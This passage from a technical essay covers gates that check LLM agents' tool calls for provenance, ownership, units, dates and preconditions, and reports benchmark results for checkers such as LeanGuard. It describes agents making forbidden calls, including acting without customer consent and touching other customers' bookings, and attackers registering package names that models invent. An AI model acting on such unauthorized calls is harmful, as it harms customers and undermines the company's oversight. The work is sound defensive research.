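The customer's identity has to come from the login or an earlier identity check, never from an argument the model wrote. Otherwise the model can supply a stranger's booking along with that stranger's customer number, and the two will match. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole call as untrusted and taking the facts from a snapshot of the company's own records. Ownership violations were common among the calls their program stopped.

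The check can't detect when an agent picks the wrong one of a customer's own records. Customers in τ²-bench's airline data have four reservations on average, so an agent could cancel the wrong trip and still pass the check. The check also blocks some legitimate requests, such as a parent changing a child's ticket or an assistant managing an employer's travel. Each record therefore needs a list of people with access, not just one owner. If the company has never recorded such permissions, the gate should pass these cases to a human.

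### Agreement with the description

Customers usually describe what they want, for example "my flight to Denver on Friday". The last check compares this description with the record identified in the call. If the booking is for Boston, the gate stops the call even though the code is real and belongs to the customer. If two bookings fit the description, the agent has to ask which one the customer means.

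*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats this kind of ambiguity as a separate type of error, in which an agent settles on one of several possible readings without asking. Its program, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to look for evidence supporting the choice of tool, each argument and the chosen reading. On one benchmark of office tasks, ProvenanceGuard let through 18.7% of unjustified actions, compared with 32.4% for a simple language-model judge, and intervened in 13.0% of successful runs, compared with 31.2%. These figures cover all three types of error, so they don't separately measure how well it compares descriptions.

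This check is the least precise of the four because a program first has to extract the details from ordinary speech. Customers may also misremember details or describe them differently from the record. They may say Friday when the flight leaves just after midnight on Saturday, or name a city when the record contains an airport code. A mismatch should therefore lead to a question rather than a refusal. The check doesn't help when the customer gives no details.

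### Preventing invented values

A builder can also make it hard for an agent to invent a value, for example by replacing a free-text field with a list of valid choices. When Chethan did this for the factory agent, the number of invented identifiers fell from 31 to none on the same 72 queries. The lists also included background on each station, but Chethan expects that plain lists would have removed most of the errors.

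A fixed list works for six factory stations but not for two million bookings. Instead, the software can build the list during the session from the customer's own records. It can also replace the raw codes with short handles, so that the model writes "booking_2" instead of copying a long code, and the software translates this into K7Q2MD. The software rejects any handle outside the list. If the list contains only the customer's own current records, this check also covers provenance, existence and ownership. But the model can easily write "booking_3" instead of "booking_2", and the check won't catch the mistake because both are real bookings. A descriptive handle like "denver_friday" makes it easier for the model to choose correctly and for a reviewer to notice a wrong choice.

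Tzanis and Klontzas took the idea furthest by having agents answer multiple-choice questions instead of writing calls. A program creates the questions from the tool's schema and the user's request, and a model picks an option for each. For a free value, the options come from the request and the schema, along with "not specified". The researchers found no invented values across 10,888 calls, but that result follows from the design, since their test counted any listed option as legitimate.

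The 174 requests that lacked a required value were more informative. The multiple-choice agents chose the right tool, filled in the stated values and reported the missing one in 86% to 94% of these cases, while the ordinary agents did so in at most 5.7%. The ordinary agents often replied without making a call, and some of those replies may have been reasonable questions. Each multiple-choice agent still wrongly filled a missing field with some other value from the request in two to six of the 174 cases. The best ordinary agent was just as accurate on values that the user had stated, at 97.2% against 97.0%.

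Much of the benefit probably comes from the "not specified" option, which a builder can add to an ordinary agent. An agent with a tool for requesting missing details can ask for a code instead of inventing one or abandoning the task. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, lists possible responses to an incomplete request, including asking the user, inferring the value from context, explaining what is missing and going ahead blindly. Asking takes some of the customer's time, so the agent should first look for the answer in the records. For example, a logged-in customer with one booking shouldn't have to type its code.

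### Package names in generated code

Programmers face the same problem when a model writes code that uses a nonexistent software package. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that could not be met, many of which named a fictional package or feature. The models answered 54% of the requests with baseless code and correctly refused 31%. One request mentioned a deadline and asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that nobody has published. Sixteen of the 17 models went along with the request, and the largest of them supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip.

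The failure rate on mathematically impossible or contradictory requests fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest, but on requests involving fictional packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. Reasoning is enough to detect a contradiction but not to determine whether anyone has published a package under a given name. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones.

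A provenance check would pass all of these names because the user supplied them. Asking the user to confirm a name wouldn't help either if the user believes the package exists. A lookup in the official package registry would catch the error, as long as nobody has registered the name. But attackers sometimes register names that models tend to invent, and then the lookup succeeds and the programmer installs the attacker's code.

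## Checking units, amounts and dates

Even if every identifier in the refund call is correct, the airline could still pay $1.92 instead of $192. Looking up 192 doesn't help, because an amount doesn't identify a record. Amounts, quantities and dates need different checks from identifiers, and the right check depends on the kind of mistake.

### What a bare number leaves out

A schema check accepts both 192 and 19,200 for `amount_cents`, because the unit appears only in the field's name and perhaps its description, which the model reads but the check ignores.

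Sometimes the request doesn't state the unit a tool expects, and the model has to recall the default. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications*, asked five models to write code that draws chip layouts. Some requests gave sizes in millimetres, but the drawing library uses micrometres. Llama models tended to assume it used millimetres, Claude models sometimes assumed nanometres, and GPT-4o occasionally assumed metres. Assuming millimetres makes a shape a thousand times too small, and assuming nanometres makes it a thousand times too large. These models date from 2024, but any tool with an undocumented default can still cause this error.

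A number can be wrong in three ways:

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dimension | An agent copies a distance of 1,200 metres into a field for seconds | A 20-minute wait that nobody asked for |
| Wrong scale | An agent enters 192 dollars in a field that counts cents | A refund of $1.92 |
| Wrong convention | A customer writes 04/03 for 4 March and the agent reads 3 April | A booking on the wrong day |

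### Dimensional analysis

Physicists catch the first kind of fault by writing the dimension of a quantity as a list of exponents. With the order (length, mass, time, money), a metre is (1, 0, 0, 0), a second is (0, 0, 1, 0) and a speed in metres per second is (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and dividing subtracts them. A program can add or compare two quantities, or put a quantity in a field, only if their lists match. The distance in the table fails this test because (1, 0, 0, 0) differs from (0, 0, 1, 0).

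The test also catches some less obvious errors. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and an agent enters 5 in a field for the total dose in milligrams. The prescribed amount is a mass divided by a mass, so its list is (0, 0, 0, 0). The field requires (0, 1, 0, 0), so the program refuses. For a patient who weighs 70 kilograms, the correct dose is 5 × 70 = 350 milligrams.

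But if the agent uses the weight in pounds, 154, it gets 770 milligrams, and the list of exponents is still (0, 1, 0, 0). The test can't catch errors of scale because the factor that converts pounds to kilograms, or dollars to cents, is a pure number with the list (0, 0, 0, 0), so leaving it out doesn't change the exponents. The test also can't catch errors of convention, such as reading 4 March as 3 April, since both are dates.

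Currencies are a partial exception. If a builder gives dollars and euros separate entries in the list, which makes sense because the exchange rate changes daily, the test will stop an agent that pays a dollar amount in euros. It will still miss an agent that confuses dollars with cents.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter and typed units

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of an error of scale. Ground software written by the contractor Lockheed Martin reported the impulse from the orbiter's thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds, the unit in the specification. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor for much of the nine-month flight. The orbiter passed about 57 kilometres above Mars instead of the planned 226, too low to survive. Both units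 measure impulse and have the same exponents (1, 1, −1, 0), so dimensional analysis would not have caught the error.

Some programming languages can make the unit part of a number's type. In F#, a programmer can declare one value in pound-force seconds and another in newton-seconds, and the compiler won't add them until the programmer multiplies one of them by a conversion factor. Pint, a Python library, attaches units to numbers while the program runs and does the conversion itself. Both approaches catch errors of scale as well as dimension, because they track units and not only dimensions.

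Typed units protect a number only while it stays inside the program. Two programs used for the Mars Climate Orbiter exchanged a file, and typed units inside each program would not have helped unless the file also carried the unit. A tool call has the same problem because a model writes it as text and another program reads it.

### How often models convert wrongly

In Phare, the benchmark described earlier for its tests of missing details, Le Jeune and colleagues test copying values separately from converting them. In 358 requests, the model only has to copy values that the user stated. In the other 340, it has to convert one value into the form the tool requires, such as pounds into kilograms. Conversion significantly lowered the models' average accuracy.

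Some of these conversions need knowledge as well as arithmetic. One request is for restaurants near Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the tool takes coordinates. The coordinates in the example answer are about 260 kilometres from the town. A model should get coordinates from a lookup tool, just as it should get a booking code from the records.

Half of the requests included instructions on date formats and a reminder to convert values. On the public part of the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse with these instructions than without them, so telling the model to be careful is not a reliable fix.

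The tools in Phare are synthetic, each test is a single request, and the scoring accepts any number within 5% of the right one, so a refund of $200 instead of $192 would pass. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), a December update that added reasoning models such as GPT-5, reported that tool use had barely improved except in Google's Gemini models, and that reasoning helped little. Models have improved a lot in the year since, so this may no longer hold.

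The size of the errors matters when choosing a check, and the best evidence on it comes from question answering. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) uses 3,600 word problems with quantities restated in equivalent forms, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres. Four of the five open-weight systems correctly answered at least 97% of the problems with converted units. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, scored 98.0% on 1,000 problems in their original wording and 69.9% when the same problems used a smaller unit.

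Of Mistral's 301 remaining errors, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten:

| Error factor | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 96 | 70 | 99 | 36 |

In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the model had to give the total length in metres. It correctly worked out 3,630 centimetres and then answered "3630 meters". The errors were concentrated in two of the four types of problem that used converted units, so the 69.9% is weak evidence about other tasks. None of the problems involved a tool call.

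### Arguments that carry their unit

The first remedy is to make the unit part of the argument:

```
issue_refund(
    reservation_id = "K7Q2MD",
    amount = {"value": "192.00", "currency": "USD"},
    payment_id = "card_4411")
```

The schema can require a currency from a fixed list. The model copies "192" and "dollars" from the conversation, and code handles any conversion. The tools that read records should return amounts in the same form, or the model will have to convert 19,200 cents back into dollars before filling in the field.

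A model can include a unit and still get it wrong. Atta-Duncan's prompts required a unit after every answer, and the model wrote "3630 meters". It had the right number and the right unit one line earlier, so it would probably have done better if it could have answered in centimetres. A field that accepts several units lets the model keep the one it was given.

Programs should match unit codes exactly, including upper and lower case. For example, "mg" is a milligram and "Mg" is a megagram, which is a billion times as much. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) reports a similar problem in a system that reads published limits on dark matter from physics papers. The system used to search a model's description of a quantity for familiar symbols, and sometimes mistook a product of two quantities for one of them. It now compares the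 full description with a reviewed list and sends any description that isn't on the list to a person.

A strict format can also cause false blocks. Atta-Duncan's first parser accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 x 10^4, which the instructions had not mentioned. It marked 1.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers in that part of the test as correct, when 98.8% were. A builder should state the accepted number formats in the tool's description and normalise harmless variants.

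### Converting in exactly one place

Once the call carries a unit, one function should do every conversion:

```
to_smallest_unit(value, currency):
    digits = DECIMALS[currency]        # USD 2, JPY 0, KWD 3
    if digits is missing:
        REFUSE "unsupported currency"
    amount = exact_decimal(value) * 10^digits
    if amount is not a whole number:
        REFUSE "too many decimal places"
    return amount
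```

The table of decimal places is necessary because not every currency divides into hundredths. The Japanese yen has no smaller unit in use, and the Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 fils. Code that always multiplies by 100 turns a refund of 5,000 yen into 500,000 yen, and a refund of 12.5 dinars into 1,250 fils, a tenth of the right amount.

The function uses exact decimal arithmetic because ordinary floating-point numbers are approximate. In Python, 19.99 × 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, and a program that drops the decimal part pays a cent too little.

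If the model also converts dollars to cents, the errors get much larger. If it turns $192 into 19,200 before calling this function, the function refunds 1,920,000 cents, or $19,200. If neither the model nor the function converts the amount, the customer gets $1.92.

Yuan and Ramanathan ran into both faults. One physics paper plotted the square of the quantity their system needed. Sometimes both the model and the code took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either way, a correct reading of the plot became wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. They then told the model to return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity, and left the square root to the code. The error on that paper fell to about 10%.

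The model still converted some values when it should not have, so each conversion function also checks whether its input has a plausible size. These quantities are small, and their squares are far smaller. If a curve is labelled as squared but its values are too large to be squares, the code skips the square root. In one case, this kept a reading within about 15% of the reference value, where a second square root would have put it off by a factor of a million. Three papers triggered the check, and one of them still had a large error from another cause.

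This project also shows the limits of the approach. Its fixed pipeline, which included these checks, matched the reference curves in 20.9% of comparisons, while an agent that chose its own method and did its own conversions matched them in 52.6%. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a central conversion function. But the agent could apply formulas that the reviewed list lacked. The fixed function is the safer choice for a company that handles only a few currencies and units, because the company can list every conversion in advance.

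### Plausible ranges

A range check refuses values outside the limits that a builder considers possible. It catches an error of factor k whenever the wrong value falls outside the limits, so its power depends on how wide the range is. Let R be the highest allowed value divided by the lowest, and suppose that the correct values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between $20 and $200 as between $200 and $2,000. The share of errors that escape is then

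1 − log(k) / log(R)

or zero if k is at least R. Here are the results for an airline with fares from $20 to $5,000, and for one whose partial refunds can be as small as $1:

| Error factor | Escape with $20–$5,000 | Escape with $1–$5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 19% |
| 100 | 17% | 46% |
| 10 | 58% | 73% |
| 4.45 | 73% | 82% |

Real amounts won't follow this distribution exactly, but the pattern should hold. A range check catches huge errors well but often misses errors like the orbiter's. Narrower limits for each route or fare class would catch more errors, but they would also block some correct amounts that are unusual.

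Yuan and Ramanathan check each measurement against a broad range for its type, which catches a mass given in millionths of an electronvolt but labeled as electronvolts. If a value is out of range, the system tests whether a known power of ten would bring it back into range. It doesn't rescale the value when it's unclear which quantity was measured, because a squared value can look like a unit error. For payments, a gate should ask about an out-of-range amount instead of rescaling it. The project's automatic checks rejected or demoted readings from 50 of 329 papers, but nobody measured how many of those were correct, so the rate of false blocks is unknown.

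### Comparison with a recorded value

The records often contain a number that the argument should match or stay below. In the refund example, the customer paid 19,200 cents and the call asks for 192. The ratio is exactly 100, which points to a confusion between dollars and cents. After reading the payment, a gate can test for this:

```
check_refund(cents, payment):
    if cents > payment.cents_not_yet_refunded:
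        REFUSE "refund exceeds the payment"
    ratio = payment.cents / cents
    if ratio == 100 or ratio == 1000:
        REFUSE "check the unit: the payment was $192.00"
    if ratio == 10:
        ASK "is this a 10% refund?"
    ALLOW
```

The gate treats a ratio of 10 differently because companies give 10% refunds. A refund of exactly 1% is much rarer, so the second test should cause few false blocks. The first test catches a conversion applied twice, because $19,200 is more than the customer paid.

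The ratio test misses errors in partial refunds. If the airline owes $50 of the $192 and the agent sends 50 cents, the ratio is 384, which doesn't point to a unit error. The gate would have to work out the $50 from the refund rules and compare it with the amount in the call. For full refunds, the tool can avoid the problem by accepting the word "full" and reading the amount from the payment.

Asking the model the same question several times is a poor substitute for a recorded value. Atta-Duncan posed 120 problems in different numerical forms and treated disagreement between the answers as a warning. Across 1,200 decisions, this produced 121 false alarms and caught one error. The method might do better on harder problems, since the systems made almost no errors on these, but it would also produce mostly false alarms for a live agent with a low error rate.

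### Dates and times

If a program swaps the day and the month, the result is sometimes impossible, such as the 3rd day of the 25th month, and the schema check will reject it. In a 365-day year, this happens for 221 dates. Another 12, such as 5 May, stay the same. The remaining 132, or 36% of the year, become a different valid date. Requiring dates in the form 2026-03-04 makes them unambiguous to the tool, but the model can still misread the customer's "04/03" before writing the date in that form.

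A program can use the weekday to check a date. If a customer asks for "Wednesday 04/03" in 2026, the program can confirm that 4 March is a Wednesday and 3 April is a Friday. It has to take the weekday from the customer's message, because a model that has misread the date may supply the weekday of the wrong date. If the customer gave no weekday, the agent can name the month in its reply, and the customer will probably notice a mistake.

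A time recorded without its time zone can cause a similar error. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours, and a customer in Los Angeles buys a ticket at 8 p.m. on 3 March and cancels at 1 p.m. the next day, 17 hours later. If the record has only the local purchase time and the gate treats it as universal time (UTC), which is eight hours ahead of Los Angeles in winter, the gate calculates that 25 hours have passed and refuses a valid request.

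Every timestamp should include its offset from UTC, such as −08:00. The "date-time" format in JSON Schema, the usual language for tool schemas, requires an offset, but many validators ignore formats unless configured to check them. The offset also shows which time is meant when a local time occurs twice. When New York put its clocks back on 1 November 2026, 1:30 a.m. occurred once at −04:00 and again an hour later at −05:00.

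## Testing preconditions against the current state

Even if the refund call has the right booking code and amount, the airline may owe nothing because the customer has not cancelled the booking. Whether a call may run depends on the facts at that moment. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions to reach a goal, developed a notation for such facts long before language models existed.

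### Preconditions and effects

The classic notation comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. It represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action a has a list of preconditions, pre(a), a list of facts it adds, add(a), and a list of facts it deletes, del(a). The action can run in state s only if s contains every fact in pre(a). Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, write the state that follows as

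γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, is the standard way to write such actions for a computer. A PDDL domain file holds the actions, and a problem file holds the objects, starting state and goal of one task. Here are two airline actions in PDDL, where `?r` stands for any reservation and `not` in an effect marks a deleted fact:

```
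(:action cancel
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (and (active ?r) (before-departure ?r))
  :effect (and (cancelled ?r) (not (active ?r))))

(:action refund
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (and (cancelled ?r) (payment-held ?r))
  :effect (and (refunded ?r) (not (payment-held ?r))))
```

Suppose a booking starts in the state {active, before-departure, payment-held}. A gate that tests these preconditions would act as follows:

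| Order | Call | Missing precondition | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | cancel | none | before-departure, payment-held, cancelled |
| | refund | none | before-departure, cancelled, refunded |
| | refund again | payment-held | no change |
| Illegal | refund first | cancelled | no change |

A permissive tool would carry out the early refund and leave the state {active, before-departure, refunded}, in which the customer has both the money and the seat. If the agent then cancels, the final state is the same as if it had followed the legal order and cancelled before refunding. A test that compares only the final records therefore can't detect the wrong order, and the airline loses money only if something stops the agent before it cancels.

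Tony Hoare introduced a similar idea to programming in 1969, now written {P} C {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Programmers later called such a pair of conditions a contract. When P is false, a Hoare contract guarantees nothing about the result, and the program may still run, as with a permissive tool. STRIPS rules the action out in that case. The STRIPS formula also specifies that everything the action doesn't mention stays the same, whereas a contract covers only what Q states.

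Shan and colleagues apply the idea to coding agents. They define H(a, s) as the set of facts that action a requires but that are false in state s, and treat the call as faulty if this set is not empty. The agent can also see from the set why the gate refused the call.

Effects are useful too, because a program can compare the state it expects after a call with the state it finds. *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio, 2025) does this for a simulated kitchen robot, using its camera input. After a call to cancel a booking, reading the booking again would reveal whether the tool had reported success without changing anything, but it couldn't undo a wrong cancellation.

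Classical planning assumes, among other things, that the planner can see the whole state, that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions, and that every action has a predictable outcome (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*). None of these assumptions holds for a live database.

### Facts the gate doesn't know

STRIPS treats any fact missing from the state as false. But a gate may lack a fact because a lookup timed out or nobody filled in a field. Treating missing facts as false is most dangerous in conditions that contain a "not". Suppose the airline forbids cancelling a trip after the customer has flown part of it, and the record has no flight status. In Python, the test `status != "flown"` is true for a missing value, so the gate allows the cancellation. In SQL, the usual database language, the same comparison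 gives "unknown".

A gate should therefore mark each precondition as true, false or unknown. It refuses the call if any precondition is false. If none is false but one is unknown, it can try another lookup and then pass the case to a person. StateMirror lets doubtful commands through. This is reasonable for a coding agent, whose failed commands usually do little harm, but not for a payment.

LeanGuard, the rule-checking program by Sankar and colleagues, takes the opposite approach, called failing closed. It treats missing or malformed data as an error and refuses a call if any relevant part of the rules produces one. This is stricter than logic that adds an "unknown" value to true and false. Suppose the policy permits a cancellation if the ticket is business class or insurance covers the reason. For a business ticket with no insurance data, that logic would allow the cancellation, because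 "true or unknown" is true, but LeanGuard would probably refuse it. Failing closed also makes the checker refuse calls because of its own bugs. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped, 72 ran into a fault in how its software handled the precision of prices.

### What lookups cost

Each state lookup takes time. To check a cancellation, a gate might look up the reservation, the payment and the status of each flight, or six lookups for a trip with four flights. At 30 milliseconds each, they take 180 milliseconds one after another or about 30 in parallel. This delay is small compared with a model call that lasts seconds, but the number of lookups matters more when the records belong to another company that charges for requests or limits them.

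A checker can avoid lookups by calculating the state from the agent's earlier actions. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon et al., 2026) does this for household tasks in a simulator. Its gate tracks five things, including what the robot is holding and which containers are open, and updates them after each step using the STRIPS effects. Checking a whole plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds and needs no language model.

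*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) offers a way to skip unnecessary reads. Builders label each tool as pure, read, write or destructive and declare which part of the state it touches. A program can then prove that a repeated read is redundant if no call in between touched that part.

Both methods assume that only the agent changes the state. This is reasonable in a simulated kitchen, but at a help desk, customers, employees and other agents can also change the database. A gate there should reuse only facts that don't change, such as the time of purchase, and look up the rest just before the call.

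### Records that change after the check

Even a fresh lookup can be out of date by the time the tool runs. A gate may find an order pending, and the warehouse may ship it before the cancellation arrives. The risk grows with the time between the lookup and the call. If a fare changes at random about once every 30 minutes, the chance of a change within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/30), which is about 0.006% for a tenth of a second and 6.4% if the customer takes two minutes to agree. The gate should therefore repeat its lookups after the customer answers.

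That shortens the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the database has to test the condition and make the change in one step. The usual method gives each record a version number that goes up with every change. The gate remembers the version it checked, and the tool makes a conditional write:

```
UPDATE reservations
SET status = 'cancelled', version = 8
WHERE id = 'K7Q2MD' AND version = 7;
```

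If someone has changed the booking since the lookup, its version is no longer 7 and the command changes nothing. The database returns a count of zero updated rows, and the gate starts again with a new lookup. Many web services offer the same protection through the If-Match header, which makes the server reject an update if the record has changed since it was read.

A version number can cause false alarms, because a new seat assignment raises it just as a departure does. The tool can instead check the preconditions in the WHERE clause, for example that the booking is active and the departure is in the future. LeanGuard compares a digest, a short code computed from only the parts of the records that permission depends on, so unrelated changes don't affect the comparison.

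Limits on totals are harder to enforce when agents act at the same time. Suppose again that the airline requires a manager's approval for compensation above $500 per customer, and a customer who has already received $200 contacts two agents at once. Each agent proposes a $200 certificate, and each gate calculates a total of $400 and allows it, so the customer ends up with $600 without a manager's approval. Version numbers on the certificates don't help, because each certificate is a new record. The airline has to keep the total in the customer's account and issue every new certificate through a conditional write to that account, so that the second one fails.

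All of this requires a tool that accepts a version or a condition. If another company's tool does not, the builder can only keep the time between the check and the call short and check the record afterwards.

### Calls with an unknown outcome

A refund call may time out after the refund has gone through. If the agent sees an error and tries again, the customer gets the money twice. The precondition `payment-held` would stop the second refund, but only if the records already show the first one.

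*Small agents should know what their tools do* includes a flag for tools that are safe to repeat, or idempotent, meaning that calling them twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling them once. Setting a booking's status to "cancelled" is idempotent, but adding $50 of credit is not.

An idempotency key, a unique string sent with the call, makes other tools safe to repeat. The payment service stores the key with the result, and when the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again. The surrounding software has to create the key, since a model might write a new one when it retries. The software shouldn't derive the key from the arguments alone, because a customer who is due $200 for each of two delays would then get only one payment. It can create one key for each action the customer approves and reuse it until the outcome is clear.

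LeanGuard's method for preventing duplicate operations needs no support from the tool. LeanGuard writes a reservation in its journal before it runs a call and later records success, failure or an unknown outcome. A single-use operation becomes unavailable as soon as it is reserved. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation, still counts any quota the call used, and doesn't retry automatically. This prevents double refunds, but if the first refund never went through, the customer has to wait until a lookup or a person finds that out.

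### Rules about the past

Some rules concern what has already happened, such as a rule that the agent must read a reservation before changing it. STRIPS can express this by having the read call add a fact like `agent-read`, but company databases rarely have a column for it. A gate therefore needs its own journal of events. LeanGuard's rules can refer to that journal with three operators:

| Operator | True if | Possible use |
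|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS p | p held at the preceding relevant event | The agent read the order's status just before changing it |
| ONCE p | p held at some earlier event | The agent has identified the customer |
| SINCE p q | q held at some earlier event, and p has held at every event after it | Nobody else has taken over the chat since Ana logged in |

The negation of ONCE expresses the rule that something may happen only once. Each operator can have a time limit, such as the last ten minutes, and a scope that restricts it to the events of one customer, conversation or record.

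Suppose an agent identifies Ana, reads her reservation, and then identifies her brother Ben, who has taken over the chat and asks for a refund. ONCE "identified Ana" is still true, so a rule that uses only this operator would allow Ben to receive Ana's refund. "No other customer identified" SINCE "identified Ana" is false, so a rule that requires it stops the call. PREVIOUS "read the reservation" is false over the whole journal, because the last event was Ben's identification, but true over only the events of that reservation.

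A gate doesn't have to search the whole journal each time. After each event n, it can update one true-or-false value per rule:

once(n) = p(n) or once(n − 1)

since(n) = q(n) or (p(n) and since(n − 1))

With a time limit, it also has to store the time of the last match.

Such rules catch near misses, in which an agent skips a required step but gets the right result by luck. For example, an agent that cancels a booking without reading it first may still leave the records correct. Blocking that call reduces risk but doesn't raise the agent's score on a test based only on the records.

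### How LeanGuard reaches a decision

LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. A permit allows a class of actions, and a call that no permit covers fails by default. A requirement adds a condition that must hold whenever it applies. A forbid rules an action out. LeanGuard allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no rule produced an error)

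A broad permit can't override a missing requirement, so a company can add a requirement without rereading all of its permits.

The policies for the τ²-bench help desks contain 45 rules for 43 tools. Each policy has one permit for all of its tools, one rule that checks the schema, and a set of requirements. None uses a forbid, because the researchers wrote every prohibition as a requirement. For example, the agent can cancel a retail order only if it has identified the customer and read the order's status, the order is pending and belongs to the customer, the reason is valid, and the customer has confirmed.

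The researchers wrote the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They defined the rules again in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events in time, and proved that, for every possible history, the running program allows a call exactly when the logical definition does. The proof excludes bugs such as a time limit that starts from the wrong event. Lean checks it once, when the researchers build the policy, so it adds no delay to a call.

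The theorem doesn't show that the rules are right. A language model helped draft them and the researchers corrected them by hand, but the proof would hold equally well for a mistaken rule. The theorem also doesn't cover the step that turns a chat into a record of consent, which a separate model call performed in the tests.

In an audit, a language-model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, flagged 88 runs in which LeanGuard had allowed every call. Some of these flags were mistakes. For instance, the judge flagged 18 roaming activations because it lacked the information that the customer's line was abroad. In other runs, the agent broke requirements that were missing from the rules, such as a limit on the total amount of extra data a customer can buy. A few runs had faulty consent records, including an approval that left out the customer's limit on what they would pay.

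### What LeanGuard stopped

Here is the full breakdown by Sankar and colleagues of the 1,702 stopped calls, some of which fall into several categories:

| Category | Calls | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | 572 | The customer had not confirmed the change (338) |
| Wrong interface | 551 | No permit covered the tool (534) |
| Missing or misplaced step | 411 | A second modification of the same retail order (158) |
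| Prohibited by the policy | 313 | An airline cancellation that the policy forbids (69) |
| Conflict with the current state | 157 | An ineligible request to pay a telecom bill (61) |
| Fault in LeanGuard's software | 72 | Precision of prices |

A gate needs the records more often than the row for conflicts with the current state shows. Ownership rules and many of the prohibitions, such as those on cancellation, also depend on the records.

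To see what happens without the gate, the researchers replayed the unguarded runs through the same rules. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed the records, in 28 of 1,390 runs. Of these, 17 broke a rule about the past, 14 conflicted with the current state and 3 broke a prohibition, with one call counted in two groups. The true number may be higher, since a replay can't check consent. Hundreds of other calls broke a rule but either failed or changed nothing.

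With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran. This follows from the design, because the rules that define a forbidden call are the same ones that stop it. Task success is a more independent measure:

| | No gate | Gate, bare refusal | Gate, refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed records | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
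| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The 3.8-point drop with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). When the agent also learned which rule it had broken, the drop was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5, but these differences are noisy because each model attempted each task only once per setting.

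Nearly all of the loss occurred in retail. The rule allowing only one modification per order is stricter than the written policy and may explain part of it. A builder should probably test each rule separately against known correct calls, because one overly strict rule can cancel out the benefit of the others. The gate prevented forbidden changes in about 2% of runs but, with bare refusals, caused nearly 4% of runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a forbidden change is than an unfinished request.

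### Who writes the preconditions

Someone has to write the preconditions, but this takes little work for a small set of actions. The gate in SAGE is about 250 lines of Python. One rule lets the robot pick up an object only if it has found the object and its hand is empty. Across four models and 38 household tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions that broke a precondition. For the simplest planner, which writes its whole plan in one attempt, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. Planners that already worked in a more structured way gained 2 to 8 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant. Preconditions check whether an action is possible, not whether it is what the user wants. On a separate benchmark, the gate made some plans more executable but didn't make them achieve the goal more often.

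A program can also learn preconditions from logs. Bui and colleagues recovered 14 of their 16 rules from records of which actions had succeeded or failed in which states. *Contract2Tool* (2026) likewise tries to use observable evidence to infer what a tool requires and what it changes. Learning from logs works in a simulator because the simulator rejects illegal actions. A permissive tool accepts them, so its logs have no failures to learn from, and a program would infer no limits on who may cancel what.

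The remaining option is to have a language model write the PDDL. The best-known evidence on this is discouraging but out of date. Zuo and colleagues gave models a description of a task and asked for the problem file. A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's files, but only 24.8% described the right task. The best model, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, reached 34.2%. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, still cite these figures as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck. Newer models do much better:

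| Study | What the model wrote | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Starting state and goal | Equivalent to the correct file | 24.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Rosa and colleagues | Starting state and goal | Equivalent to the correct file | 93–98% (GPT-5.5), 100% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Rosa and colleagues | The same, with numbers or times | Exact match | 7–25% (both models) |
| Balyo and colleagues | Goal only | Comparison or expert review | 92–96% (six models from 2025) |
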